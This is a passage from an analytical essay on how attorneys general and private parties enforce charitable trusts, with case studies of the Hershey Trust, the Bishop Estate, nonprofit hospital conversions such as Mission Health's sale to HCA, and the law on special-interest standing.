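| Trustees abandon the sale, 18 September 2002 | $73.81 | $65.00 | nearly −12% |

The share prices of three other chocolate makers made no comparable jump or fall on those days. Klick and Sitkoff also ran checks designed for studies of one company, since a single stock can move sharply by chance.

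Klick and Sitkoff reasoned that capable trustees would already have used their 77% of the votes to make the company as valuable as possible, so news that they might give up control should have barely raised the price of other investors' shares. The price jumped, so investors apparently expected the company to be worth much more without the trustees in control. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust lost about $850 million of that, which was 15% of its value in 2002 and roughly $67,000 for every resident of Hershey.

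A buyer may pay extra for control even when the present owners run a company well. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trustees could have taken that premium for the school, so the trust lost money whatever the reason for the higher price. This is convincing for the trust, but less so as an argument that society as a whole lost $2.7 billion. If a buyer had overpaid, much of the trust's gain would have come from the buyer's own shareholders, and if new owners had raised profits by closing an old factory, some of the gain would have come from the workers. Hershey's share price doesn't reflect either loss.

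The estimate also attributes the whole loss to Fisher, although the largest fall in the share price followed a vote by the trustees. The shares fell by 4% on the day Morgan granted the injunction, but recovered more than half of that the next day, when newspapers reported that legal experts expected the trustees to win their appeal. The trustees could have continued the case. They said that Wrigley's offer, which was partly in shares, would still have left 36% of the trust's assets in the combined company. They also faced a hostile attorney general and town, and a legislature preparing to change the law, and some felt that Fisher had betrayed them.

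### The case for Fisher

Fisher had better arguments than his advertisements suggest. Milton Hershey kept the company as the trust's main asset from 1918 until he died in 1945. He put the school, the factory and the town side by side, gave children from three nearby counties preference for places, and set up other trusts for local residents. Morgan thought a full hearing should consider whether a sale would conflict with this plan. He also pointed out that Pennsylvania had not required the trustees of older trusts to diversify, and that the trust's own investment consultant had never known the school to be short of money. The injunction only delayed a sale that could not have been reversed once completed.

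An official who represents the public has some reason to consider what residents stood to lose besides wages, even though an economist calculating shareholders' wealth can leave it out. August Memmi, a township supervisor, told Florida Trend that his parents' and grandparents' generations had worked for Milton Hershey and that the town would lose its identity without the company.

The argument from the founder's wishes has several weaknesses. The deed names the school and gives the trustees full power over investments. In 1929, according to a filing by the trustees, Milton Hershey planned to merge his company with two others, Kraft-Phenix and Colgate-Palmolive-Peet. The merger would have ended the trust's voting control, and only the stock market crash prevented it. Keeping the company also didn't guarantee the jobs, since the company announced layoffs in 2007.

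The argument that the school had enough money also fits badly with Morgan's 1999 ruling. If the trustees must care for as many children as the income allows, a larger income should mean more children. Brody criticised Morgan for preventing the trustees from spending their surplus on a related purpose and then using that surplus as a reason not to seek more. She argued that when a charity cannot use some of its wealth, the benefit passes to whoever has power over it. In 2002 the town had that power, and one campaigner there said "our cash cow is safe" to celebrate when the sale was called off.

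Pennsylvania's legislature soon wrote much of Fisher's position into a statute, signed on 6 November 2002. Trustees of a charitable trust must now consider how their investment decisions will affect a community that depends on one of the trust's businesses. If the settlor gave them a controlling stake in a public company, they must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling it. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary, judged by the company's survival and the harm to the trust or its purpose. The senate passed the bill 48 to 1. Klick and Sitkoff called it a radical departure from the usual law of trust investment. An attorney general who puts the town's economy ahead of the school's income can now rely on a statute that Fisher did not have when he sued.

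### The reforms undone and the alumni shut out

In November 2002 ten trustees left the board, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four new members joined, one of them a former attorney general. On 27 June 2003 Fisher, still in office, and the new board replaced the July 2002 reform agreement, saying that the change of trustees had made the earlier reforms unnecessary. Yet Fisher's office had concluded in 2001 that a change of trustees would not be enough.

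Fisher's press release said the new agreement would prevent conflicts of interest and ensure that the school served poor children. The agreement did require his office's consent before the school bought goods from companies connected with board members. But it dropped the income limits for admissions and the foster care programme, according to Pellegrini, and the trustees could now send an annual written report instead of meeting officials twice a year. The office also had less reason than before to press the trustees, because Fisher had announced the new board himself and any finding against it would have reflected on him.

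In September 2003 the alumni association asked the Orphans' Court to restore the 2002 agreement. The court dismissed the case for lack of standing, but the Commonwealth Court reversed that decision 4–3 in January 2005. Pellegrini wrote for the majority that the association had a special interest in the trust that allowed it to sue alongside the attorney general. Milton Hershey had created the association, its members had grown up in the school's care, and it had worked with the school for more than seventy years. It had also helped pay for the inquiry whose results the attorney general's office was now abandoning. The association wanted only to learn why the office had changed its mind, so the majority saw almost no risk of vexatious litigation. The dissenters replied that the deed gave the association no role, and that letting it sue would interfere with the attorney general's work.

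The attorney general's office, the trust company and the school appealed. In December 2006 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled 5–0 against the alumni in *In re Milton Hershey School*. Under the deed, children cease to be beneficiaries when they finish their schooling, so most of the association's members were people whom the Hersheys had expressly excluded. The justices contrasted them with a Catholic diocese that had won standing in an earlier case because the settlor had given its bishop a part in choosing scholarship winners. The association itself, the court said, "loses nothing and gains nothing" from the lawsuit. The court found its members' concern commendable but held that it did not entitle them to act as a "shadow board". It said they should raise any objections to the attorney general's actions with the attorney general.

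The justices' reading of the deed is reasonable, but it almost completely separates the right to sue from the will to do so. The alumni had spent years and millions of dollars on the trust's affairs, yet they could not sue because they stood to gain nothing. The attorney general's office could have sued, but it was defending the agreement the alumni wanted to overturn.

### From the golf course to 2026

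In 2006 the school bought a struggling local golf course for $12 million. Four years later the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that the purchase had helped the course's investors. Protect The Hersheys' Children, a campaign group, included the article as an exhibit to its *Letter to the Honorable Eric A. Holder, Jr* (2014), which took its complaints about the trust to the US attorney general. By 2010 LeRoy Zimmerman, who had served two terms as Pennsylvania's attorney general, headed the school's board. State officials who looked into the board's decisions would therefore be investigating a former head of their own office. His presence on the board is not evidence of wrongdoing, and he presumably knew charity law well.

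The attorney general's office opened an inquiry after the newspaper's report. In February 2011 the trust company's ousted president told a court there had been serious financial irregularities, so officials also had an insider's account. The office ended the inquiry with another reform agreement in 2013.

Despite that agreement, the trustees were feuding in 2016, when the trust was worth $12 billion. One had faced an internal investigation for helping his son get an internship at a firm that managed some of the trust's money. The trust dismissed its compliance officer after his letter describing the feuds leaked. The attorney general's office then threatened to go to court to remove trustees unless they settled by the end of July.

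Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reaches In-Principle Reform Agreement* (2016) gives the main terms of the trust's settlement with the attorney general's office, as described by people familiar with them. Trustees would serve for no more than ten years, three would leave by the end of 2016 and two more by the end of 2017, and the office would have thirty days to object to new trustees. The agreement also capped trustees' pay, but not what they earned as directors of Hershey and other affiliated companies. Ric Fouad, a former president of the alumni association, said the office had wasted its chance to get deeper reforms.

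Electoral motives alone do not easily explain this episode. The attorney general, Kathleen Kane, had lost her law licence and was not standing for re-election, yet her office made one of its strongest threats against the trustees. Her staff may simply have thought it their duty. The leaked letter had also made the trust's troubles public and given the office much of the information it needed, so a case was unusually easy to bring.

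Between 2002 and 2016 the office made four agreements with the trustees. It took them to court only once, to stop the sale. In that case it was defending the town's interest and had conceded that the trust would probably gain from the sale. It negotiated in the other disputes, which concerned the trustees' own conduct. Settlements can be effective, as the 2016 departures show, but the office replaced the 2002 agreement within a year, and nobody else could enforce it.

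The trust is still heavily invested in Hershey. In 2016 Hershey shares made up more than two-thirds of its investments, a larger proportion than when the trustees tried to sell. That summer Hershey turned down a $23 billion offer from the food company Mondelez. The risk that worried the trustees in 2002 remains. Hershey's share price fell by a fifth between the end of February and late April 2026, from $236.28 to $188.62, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Hershey stock sell-off* (2026). The trust company sold 30,000 shares that April as part of what it called a long-term strategy to diversify. The Consumer Daily valued them at just over $5.7 million, about 0.05% of the whole trust's value ten years earlier.

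### The Bishop Estate

Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a great-granddaughter of Hawaii's first king, died in 1884 and left her lands in trust to found the Kamehameha Schools. By the 1990s the trust, then known as the Bishop Estate, was worth billions of dollars and owned more land than any other private landowner in Hawaii. Under her will, the justices of Hawaii's supreme court chose its five trustees. In the mid-1990s each trustee received more than $800,000 a year. The trustees included a former speaker of the state house and a former president of the state senate.

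This way of choosing trustees gave many powerful people a reason to leave the estate alone. Legislators could hope to become trustees one day. Judges heard disputes about trustees whom their own supreme court had appointed. Hawaii's governor appoints the attorney general and the senate must confirm the choice, so an attorney general who took on the trustees might later need votes from the trustees' former colleagues.

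Students, teachers and alumni protested against the trustees in 1997. That August five prominent people in Hawaii, among them a federal judge and a law professor, published a long newspaper essay called "Broken Trust", which accused the trustees of mismanagement and criticised the justices' appointments. Within days the governor, Ben Cayetano, told his attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. In December four of the five justices said they would stop appointing trustees. Bronster later asked a court to remove the trustees.

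The allegations were much more serious than a disagreement about how to run a school. Klick and Sitkoff call the estate perhaps the best-known example of charitable trust mismanagement, with extensive misappropriation of its assets. Brody, who thinks attorneys general often interfere too much with charities, approved of the action against what she called "self-dealing trustees". She also cites court papers in which interim trustees said the estate had considered moving to the Cheyenne River Sioux Reservation in South Dakota to escape oversight by Hawaii and the IRS. The plan stalled because a trust needed court approval to move.

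Cayetano won re-election in 1998 and nominated Bronster for another term. On 28 April 1999 the senate rejected her by 14 votes to 11. Senators had other complaints about her, and it is hard to know how much the investigation influenced each of them. But she was trying to remove a former senate president from one of the best-paid posts in the state, and many people in Hawaii saw the vote as retaliation.

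If it was retaliation, it did not keep the trustees in office. The IRS had been auditing the estate and warned that it would withdraw the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. On 6 May a judge removed one trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, in a suit that two other trustees had brought. The next day another judge temporarily removed four of the five, including Lindsey, and accepted the fifth's offer to step aside. All five had left permanently by the end of the year.

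The IRS was well placed to act because Hawaii's senators had no say over its officials' jobs. Its threat to revoke the schools' tax exemption was also powerful. Brody has observed that few charities can afford to fight the agency over their exemption, since they may lose donors and other tax benefits before a court decides. But if the IRS had carried out the threat, the schools would have paid the extra tax, not the trustees whose conduct had caused the trouble. The threat worked because a case for removing the trustees was already before the court, and a judge could remove them before the IRS revoked the exemption.

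### Whose interest the enforcer serves

An attorney general who lacks motive leaves a trust alone until somebody else makes a case easy or popular. The Pennsylvania office came close to this in the 1990s, when it dealt with some of the alumni's complaints but took about a decade to investigate the trust as a whole. Bronster, by contrast, had instructions from the governor, public support and strong evidence, and she acted, but the senate could punish her for it. In the terms used earlier, the personal penalty for enforcement lowered *V*, the enforcer's other gains and losses. Her successors could see that penalty even if it had not deterred her.

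Fisher's *V* was high in 2002, but it depended on the gratitude of voters in central Pennsylvania. The school's roughly 1,300 pupils were too young to vote, and the future pupils who might have gained from a richer trust did not yet know they would attend. His case suggests that publicity does not always make up for weak enforcement. Publicity helped the Bishop Estate's beneficiaries because the public was angry with the trustees for failing the schools, whereas the anger in Hershey was over a plan that would probably have made the school richer.

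These problems call for different remedies. A larger budget or a helpful informant may be enough to get an indifferent official to act. Neither would have done much to protect Bronster, who needed a job that the trustees' allies could not take away. An official with Fisher's incentives might use extra money and powers against the beneficiaries, and Pennsylvania's 2002 statute now makes that easier. Letting the alumni sue as well would at least have put someone in court to argue for the children, although the alumni association also opposed the sale.

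## Hospital and health-insurer conversions

Mike Fisher had to persuade a judge to stop the Hershey sale, and he had only a few weeks before the trustees could sign a contract. For nonprofit hospitals and health insurers, some states put the burden on the seller instead. In those states, an official must approve a *conversion*, which moves a nonprofit's business or assets into for-profit ownership, before it can go ahead. Under this system of *prior approval*, an official who does nothing holds up the deal, so the parties have good reason to provide facts that the official would otherwise need a lawsuit to get.

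Suppose a buyer offers $200 million for a nonprofit hospital worth $300 million, saving $100 million. If the attorney general can only sue after the sale, with a one in ten chance of suing and an even chance of winning any suit, the buyer can expect to repay $5 million. If the deal needs the attorney general's consent, the buyer must offer a price the office will accept or go without the hospital. The office still keeps none of the extra $100 million, so its share *s* remains zero, but its cost *c* is much lower because it can refuse consent by letter.

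### Health Net and Blue Cross of California

Before California had a rule of this kind for hospitals, it had one for health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide members' care for a fixed fee. A nonprofit HMO that became a for-profit company had to give its full market value to a charitable foundation, and the state's Department of Corporations had to approve the conversion. The premise was that the public should benefit from the success an HMO had achieved while exempt from tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Joins the Crowded Field Seeking Health Net*.

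In 1991 the managers of one such HMO, Health Net, proposed to take it over for $108 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net* reported that the 32 managers would put up $1.5 million and Health Net itself would pay the rest over fifteen years. If those payments were equal and carried no interest, they were worth only about $61 million at a discount rate of 8%. Consumers Union, the nonprofit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, complained that the offer vastly understated Health Net's value. After the publicity, Humana, a hospital company, bid $225 million. The managers knew Health Net better than any regulator did and would gain from a low valuation, so a rival's bid was much better evidence of its value than their own figure. When Health Net converted in 1992, a new foundation received about $300 million.

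Blue Cross of California, another nonprofit insurer, moved most of its assets to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. State regulators approved this without any formal payment to charity, according to *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets*, a guide by the health advocacy group Community Catalyst. The Department of Corporations later decided that the transaction had failed to protect the charity's assets. Blue Cross was still tax-exempt, and the state argued that the insurer owed Californians the value of everything it owned, including its 80% stake in WellPoint.

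In May 1994 Blue Cross announced a further $100 million for health programmes. It had already chosen groups to receive $25 million and would name the others in September, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, so the insurer would have decided both the amount and the recipients. Harry Snyder of Consumers Union called the proposals inadequate. Gary Mendoza, the state's Commissioner of Corporations, who had to approve WellPoint's conversion, also objected. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, he thought $100 million fell far short of what the company had come to be worth as a charity. After negotiations, Blue Cross agreed to hand over all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion, to two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

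The $100 million offer was about 3% of the final sum. Prior approval explains only part of the difference, because the regulators had the same power in 1993 and asked for almost nothing. Legislators and consumer groups then turned the first approval into a public controversy. Consumers Union had no veto, but its criticism made it politically risky for regulators to ask for so little again. Blue Cross also still needed the state's permission to finish what it had started. Without that requirement, the state would have had to sue over a transaction that its own officials had approved.

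### California's hospital statute

In 1996 California's legislature gave the attorney general similar power over nonprofit hospitals. The California Legislature's *Corporations Code* requires a hospital to notify the attorney general, and obtain written consent, before it enters into an agreement to transfer a material amount of its assets or control to a for-profit company. The attorney general decides what information the notice must contain and has to make the public part of the file available to anyone who wants it. (The statute covers only health facilities, so it did not govern OpenAI's restructuring.)

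The attorney general then has 90 days to consent, refuse or consent on conditions, and can take another 45 if the deal changes, involves several hospitals or needs outside expertise. No clause treats a missed deadline as consent. Before deciding, the office must hold at least one public meeting in the hospital's county, with at least 14 days' notice in a local newspaper and in the main languages spoken at the hospital. Nurses, patients and neighbours can supply facts there that the seller has left out.

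The attorney general may consider any relevant factor. The statute's list includes the deal's effect on local health care, whether insiders will profit, whether anyone has manipulated the hospital's value downwards, and whether the price is fair market value. It defines fair market value as the most likely price in an open market between prudent, well-informed parties with enough time to find each other. Health Net's managers would have struggled to meet that test. The office can hire its own experts to value the hospital, and the seller must pay their fees and the office's direct costs. Without those payments, a state with half a staff position for overseeing charities could not afford to value a hospital.

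The proceeds remain charitable property and often go to a new foundation. The attorney general considers whether the seller's plans for the proceeds fit the purpose for which the seller held its assets.

The statute also lets the attorney general hire monitors for the years after the sale and charge the seller or the buyer, depending on which has to comply. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 651* (2017) added an express right to seek court orders enforcing the conditions and to recover legal fees for each violation the office remedies. Before that took effect in 2018, the statute detailed how to impose conditions but did not expressly provide for enforcing them in this way.

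### Caritas Christi and Steward

An official's leverage is greatest just before closing, when the buyer has spent heavily on the deal but does not yet own the hospital. After closing, the official has to prove a case within a budget, like any other enforcer.

Caritas Christi, a group of six Catholic hospitals in eastern Massachusetts, was short of money and had an underfunded pension plan. In 2010 it agreed to sell itself to the private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management in a deal valued at $895 million. The attorney general, Martha Coakley, approved the sale that October while she was running for re-election. The buyer, soon known as Steward Health Care, took on the pensions. It also promised to spend $400 million on the hospitals and to keep them open for at least three years. Coakley's office could sue to enforce these promises, and it monitored Steward for five years.

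The office published its last monitoring report at the end of 2015. The following year Steward sold its hospital buildings for about $1.25 billion and began renting them back, which raised cash for its owners but added a permanent expense for the hospitals. It also went to court to avoid giving the state's health data agency company-wide audited accounts. Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the original six, closed at the end of August with about five weeks' notice, although Massachusetts rules called for 120 days.

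The promise to keep Carney open had expired long before then, so the attorney general could not have enforced it. An order to perform it would have done little against a company that could not pay its bills. The approval is easier to defend, because without a buyer Caritas might have closed hospitals much sooner, and thousands of workers would have had a weaker claim to their pensions. But the monitoring lasted five years, while Cerberus could profit by taking money out of the company for as long as it owned it.

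### Mission Health and HCA

North Carolina's attorney general obtained longer promises. In August 2018 Mission Health, a nonprofit hospital group based in Asheville, agreed to sell itself to HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital company in the United States. The $1.5 billion sale led to the creation of a foundation, Dogwood Health Trust, according to Carolina Public Press.

State law gave the attorney general, Josh Stein, less power than his Californian counterpart had. Mission had to give 30 days' notice, and Stein could ask for 30 more, during which the parties could not close. Even so, the parties waited four and a half months for his letter of "nonobjection", which came in January 2019. They presumably preferred a delay to the risk of a lawsuit over a $1.5 billion purchase.

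Stein used the time well in several respects. He found an undisclosed potential conflict of interest on Mission's board and had the board vote again, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care*. HCA agreed to build a 120-bed psychiatric hospital, accept an independent monitor, and move the end date of its promises about facilities and services from 2024 to 2029. According to the department's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Steins Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023), Stein also made sure he could enforce the promises himself.

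He left unchanged the clause that later mattered most, in which HCA promised that for ten years it would "not discontinue the provision of" listed services at Mission Hospital, including cancer treatment and emergency and trauma care. The N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) quotes the emails in which Mission and HCA negotiated this wording. Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted a general commitment to keep the hospital's services as they were. HCA insisted on a literal list, and Paulus gave way, writing that if the two sides didn't trust each other, they shouldn't do the deal.

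During Stein's review, one of his lawyers, Jennifer Harrod, told colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels. "That's not what the APA says," she added, referring to the asset purchase agreement. HCA had told Stein's office it would not have agreed to such a term. It might have walked away if Stein had insisted, or it might have accepted a compromise, but the review was his office's best opportunity to press for the term.

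#### Who could enforce the promises

Under the agreement, Dogwood has the first right to enforce HCA's promises about services. The attorney general can act on Dogwood's behalf only after notifying it that it has failed to enforce them and then waiting 40 days. Dogwood's lawyer, Rachel Ryan, told Carolina Public Press that the only remedy is *specific performance*, which requires a party to keep its promise rather than pay damages. A suit would therefore have cost Dogwood money without bringing any in, so Dogwood had no more financial motive to sue than an attorney general.

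Buncombe County, which includes Asheville, had a stronger motive to act because long waits at Mission's emergency department had periodically left it without an available ambulance. A judge refused to let the county join the attorney general's suit, partly because it had not signed the purchase agreement, according to WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024).

Dogwood paid the monitor, at first the consulting firm Gibbins Advisors, out of money meant for the region's health. The monitor was slow to warn of problems. By the summer of 2023 it had held no public listening session since April 2021, and it scheduled four after Stein's office complained. WUNC's *N.C. Attorney General Josh Stein sues HCA Healthcare over alleged breach* (2023) reported that when Stein sued that December, HCA replied that the monitor had confirmed the company's compliance in the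 latest review. Mission's chief executive also signed a form each year stating that the hospital had continuously offered the listed services.

Many of the warnings came from elsewhere. Stein's office had received more than 500 complaints about HCA's facilities across the state, according to Healthcare Dive. Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed* reports, citing the attorney general's office, that federal inspectors have found patients at Mission in "immediate jeopardy", their most serious finding, four times in five years, most recently in January 2026. After Jeff Jackson succeeded Stein in 2025, the monitor also found that HCA might be breaking the agreement, and Dogwood and Jackson agreed.

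Stein had trouble getting information from HCA once it owned the hospital. Writing for the attorney general's office, Walters (2023) asked in *Oncology Services Follow up Letter* what HCA would do for blood-cancer patients if local specialists could no longer treat them safely. When Stein issued a formal investigative demand about hospital practices, HCA's lawyers called it "legally improper and unenforceable", according to Asheville Watchdog's *HCA lawyers blast AG's investigative demand as legally improper*. They argued that the attorney general's investigative powers did not extend to checking whether a company had kept a contract. HCA's refusal delayed only his investigation, whereas a refusal to answer his questions in 2018 could have held up the sale.

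#### The lawsuit

Stein notified Dogwood of the alleged breach on 31 October 2023 and sued 44 days later. The North Carolina Department of Justice (2023) announced that he was asking for an order restoring emergency and cancer care to their level before the sale. He was running for governor at the time, so he had an electoral motive, as Fisher had in Pennsylvania. This time, what the public wanted also served the charity's purpose. Jackson continued the suit after Stein won his election, which suggests that it did not depend on Stein's campaign.

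Jones reported in *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care* that HCA defended itself by arguing that the agreement is "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required". On HCA's reading, it would break its promise only if it completely eliminated a listed service. Jackson maintains that HCA must provide at least as much as Mission did before the sale, and that a service can be so poor that the hospital has in effect discontinued it.

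On 27 July 2026 Judge Julianna Theall Earp decided part of the dispute. She rejected HCA's argument that it only had to supply rooms, staff and equipment for any doctors who chose to use them, and held that HCA must make the services themselves available to patients. But she found both readings of "shall not discontinue" reasonable and left the choice between them for trial.

HCA also cited Harrod's email to argue that the attorney general had known in 2018 what the clause meant and could not now claim otherwise. Earp declined to rule for HCA on this point because the record did not show that Stein shared Harrod's view or that HCA had relied on it. But she agreed that such a defence would not impair the attorney general's governmental powers, since his right to enforce the agreement came from the contract. An attorney general who relies on a contract may therefore face defences that courts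 are reluctant to allow against a state enforcing its own laws.

The court had set no trial date when Earp ruled, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. In October HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement, which a local state senator called "grasping at straws", according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority* (2026). The ten-year period ends in early 2029. HCA must continue the services after that, but it will then have an additional exemption if it cannot find enough qualified staff. HCA had a reason to avoid delay in 2018, when it was waiting to buy the hospital. Now that it owns the hospital, delay harms patients instead if Jackson is right about the promise.

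The state has regained some leverage when HCA has needed another permission. When HCA applied to add hospital beds in western North Carolina, Stein opposed the application, and the state health department gave the beds to another provider. Stein cited competition rather than the broken promises he alleged, but a buyer that expects to need such permissions has a reason to stay on good terms with officials. Stein had less leverage when HCA closed an operating room at a smaller hospital for several months. HCA settled that complaint by agreeing to keep the room open for five months beyond the end of the ten years.

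### Effects on care and premiums

Caritas and Mission became well known because things went wrong, so they are a poor guide to conversions in general. In a 2014 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points, against 0.4 in the comparison group over the same period. Death rates among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, did not change significantly relative to the comparison group, and neither did the proportion of poor patients.

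This is fairly good evidence against assuming that conversion harms patients. It is weaker evidence on whether reviewers should demand promises about care, since some of the hospitals may have kept up their services because a reviewer made them promise to. An average can also look fine despite a few very bad outcomes, and the mortality figures exclude younger patients.

The results for insurers are less reassuring. The economist Leemore Dafny studied conversions of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers in 11 states and found that premiums rose by roughly 13% in markets where the converting insurer had a large share. Rival insurers raised their prices too. This complicates the success of the Blue Cross of California case, because a buyer will pay more for an insurer whose prices it expects to raise. A reviewer who holds out for full market value may therefore obtain a larger foundation partly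 at the expense of future policyholders. The foundation may do a great deal of good, but not necessarily for the people who pay the higher premiums.

### Objections to prior approval

Fisher's conduct in the Hershey case suggests that an elected reviewer may favour local interests over the charity's. This is less of a worry with hospitals, because caring for local people is usually the charity's purpose. But an attorney general may still insist on keeping a half-empty hospital open because closing it would be unpopular, even if patients would do better at a larger one nearby.

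Conditions also lower the sale price. If a buyer must run a ward that loses $10 million a year for ten years, it will cut its offer for the hospital by up to the present value of those losses, somewhat under $100 million, and the foundation will receive that much less. The public is in effect paying for the ward with charitable funds, so if the buyer closes it early and nobody makes it reopen, the public has paid for care it does not receive.

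Demanding conditions can drive buyers away. The title of *Surviving the AG Conversion Process* (2014), a guide for Californian hospitals by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that sellers see the review as an ordeal. In 2015 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, agreed to let Prime Healthcare buy six hospitals from a Catholic charity, but required it to keep several of them open for ten years. Prime withdrew, saying the conditions were too heavy. An investment firm took over with Harris's approval, and the hospitals' parent went bankrupt in 2018. One of the six hospitals closed in 2020 despite Harris's conditions, though Prime might have done no better.

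The most serious objection is that reviewers accept promises they cannot police, and they have a motive to do so. An attorney general can take credit for a list of conditions on the day of approval, while enforcing them may fall to a successor. Coakley had been out of office for more than nine years when Steward went bankrupt. California's rules on monitoring costs and legal fees make enforcement less expensive, but the attorney general must still choose to pursue a buyer that may have powerful friends and good lawyers.

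Reviewers can avoid some of this by getting more of what they want before the sale closes. The attorney general can secure a fair price, an independent foundation and a clear contract in a few months, while the parties are eager to cooperate, but has to monitor promises about staffing and quality for a decade. In the Mission sale, Stein was satisfied with the price, and Dogwood did not have to sue to get the money. HCA's promise about cancer and trauma care took effect at the same time, and seven years later the two sides still disagree about what it means.

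## Letting donors, insiders and others sue

Trustees can neglect a ranch or break up a botanical library without the consent that selling a hospital requires, so somebody has to sue them. For such cases, courts and legislatures have made exceptions to exclusive standing that allow suits by people who run the charity, people it is meant to help, donors, and private citizens who first get an official's permission. How much each exception improves enforcement depends on whether the new plaintiff has a motive to sue and whether that motive fits the charity's purpose.

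### Directors and trustees

In 1961 the board of a Californian college of osteopathy, a branch of medicine that emphasises the muscles and skeleton, began seeking accreditation for it as an ordinary medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23, alleging that the college held more than $1.5 million for teaching osteopathy. The attorney general refused to let them sue in his name as relators and argued that only he could sue. He said he had no information on whether the board was diverting the college's assets, yet had concluded that the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest".

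In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California let the three trustees go ahead with their suit. The court reasoned that the usual fear of harassing lawsuits did not apply, because trustees are few and already responsible for the charity. It added that the attorney general had applied the wrong test, because a charity's assets must serve the purpose for which it received them, even if some other use would also benefit the public. Mike Fisher's argument in the Hershey case, that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, is hard to reconcile with that rule.

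*Holt* gave the people with the best information a right to sue, but it did little about their reluctance to use it. Suing colleagues is embarrassing, and a director who does so may lose their seat on the board. Debra Turner was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a Californian charity named after her late partner. In 2017 she sued her four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with Prebys's disinherited son, which reduced what the foundation would receive from Prebys's estate. That November the four re-elected one another but not her. Two lower courts held that she could not continue the case because she was no longer a director.

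In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the Supreme Court of California unanimously disagreed. The statutes let a director "bring an action", and Turner was a director when she brought hers. The judges reasoned that otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end a case by voting the plaintiff off the board. California's attorney general supported Turner, as did the lead drafters of the American Law Institute's restatement on charitable nonprofits, according to CCBJ's *Cooley Secures Landmark California Supreme Court Victory Bolstering Whistleblower Safeguards for Charities*, an account by her lawyers' firm. An attorney general who wants help with enforcement has good reason to welcome these suits, because the directors pay to start them and the office can still take part.

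The ruling protects only directors who file before their colleagues remove them, and those directors may have mixed motives. Turner may have had personal reasons to oppose paying Prebys's son, who had planned to argue that she had unduly influenced his father, but she may still have been right that the settlement was bad for the charity. Directors often sue because they have fallen out with the rest of the board. A quarrel may be needed to overcome their reluctance to sue, but it makes their judgement of the breach less reliable.

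### People with a special interest

Under *special-interest standing*, a private person can sue if they have a stake in a charity distinct from the general public's. In the simplest case, a trust must pay its income to a named school or church, which can sue if the money does not arrive. *Standing To Enforce Trusts* (Halbach 2008) extends this to a charity that would receive the property if the first recipient broke the terms. In the enforcement inequality, such a charity's share *s* of the recovery is close to one, which gives it the financial motive that an attorney general lacks, but also a motive to see breaches where there are none.

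Courts find it harder to decide whether members of the group a charity is meant to help can sue. Halbach, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's current restatement of trust law, thought the best guide was *Hooker v. Edes Home*, a 1990 decision from the District of Columbia. The Edes Home gave poor, elderly widows in Georgetown a free place to live, and it had never been full. Its trustees asked a court to let them close it and transfer the assets to a home elsewhere. Several widows eligible to live at the Edes Home wanted to oppose the plan.

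The appeal court let them sue because the group was small and distinct enough to have an interest of its own, and closing the home threatened all its members at once. A widow would have had no standing to complain that the trustees had given a room to somebody else, because every such choice could lead to another lawsuit. On similar reasoning, Halbach would let pupils who might reasonably expect a scholarship sue to keep the fund for scholarships. In the Axtell case, the Missouri court required something closer to a present right to the money and refused to let the 6,000 parents and children sue.

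Mary Grace Blasko, Curt Crossley and David Lloyd reviewed the American cases in 1993 and identified five factors that influence whether a court finds a special interest:

1. how extraordinary the challenged act and the requested remedy are;
2. whether there are signs of fraud or misconduct;
3. whether the attorney general is available and effective;
4. what kind of group the charity benefits, and how the group is related to it;
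5. circumstances particular to the case, including whether the suit is socially desirable.

The third factor matters most for the argument about under-enforcement, because it makes the enforcer's inaction a reason to let somebody else sue. Some courts have relied on it heavily. In Maine in 1978, the attorney general sat on the authority accused of mismanaging a state park, so the judges let several park users sue. In Hawaii ten years later, the city of Honolulu was the trustee of Kapiolani Park and the attorney general sided with the city. The judges held that members of the public could sue, because leaving them without recourse would be "shocking to the conscience of the court".

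In August 2026 Massachusetts's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, reached the opposite result on similar facts in the dispute over George Robert White's fund. The state has long been strict about who may sue. In 1997 the same court refused to let two lifelong members of the Christian Science church sue over television ventures that had left large debts. The attorney general had received the court papers but had not joined the case. The Massachusetts judges deferred to the attorney general's decision not to act, whereas the judges in Hawaii considered what would happen if such a decision was wrong.

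Other states accept the exception but apply it narrowly. In New York, a historical society claimed to be an intended beneficiary of a foundation that had received $81 million and existed partly to support historical societies. It lost in 2015 because the foundation's documents did not name it and the group of possible recipients was not "sharply defined and limited in number", according to New York Appellate Digest's *A Party Which Is Merely a Possible Beneficiary of a Charitable Trust*. A narrow rule limits the number of plaintiffs but also favours charities with vague purposes, which are already the hardest to hold to account.

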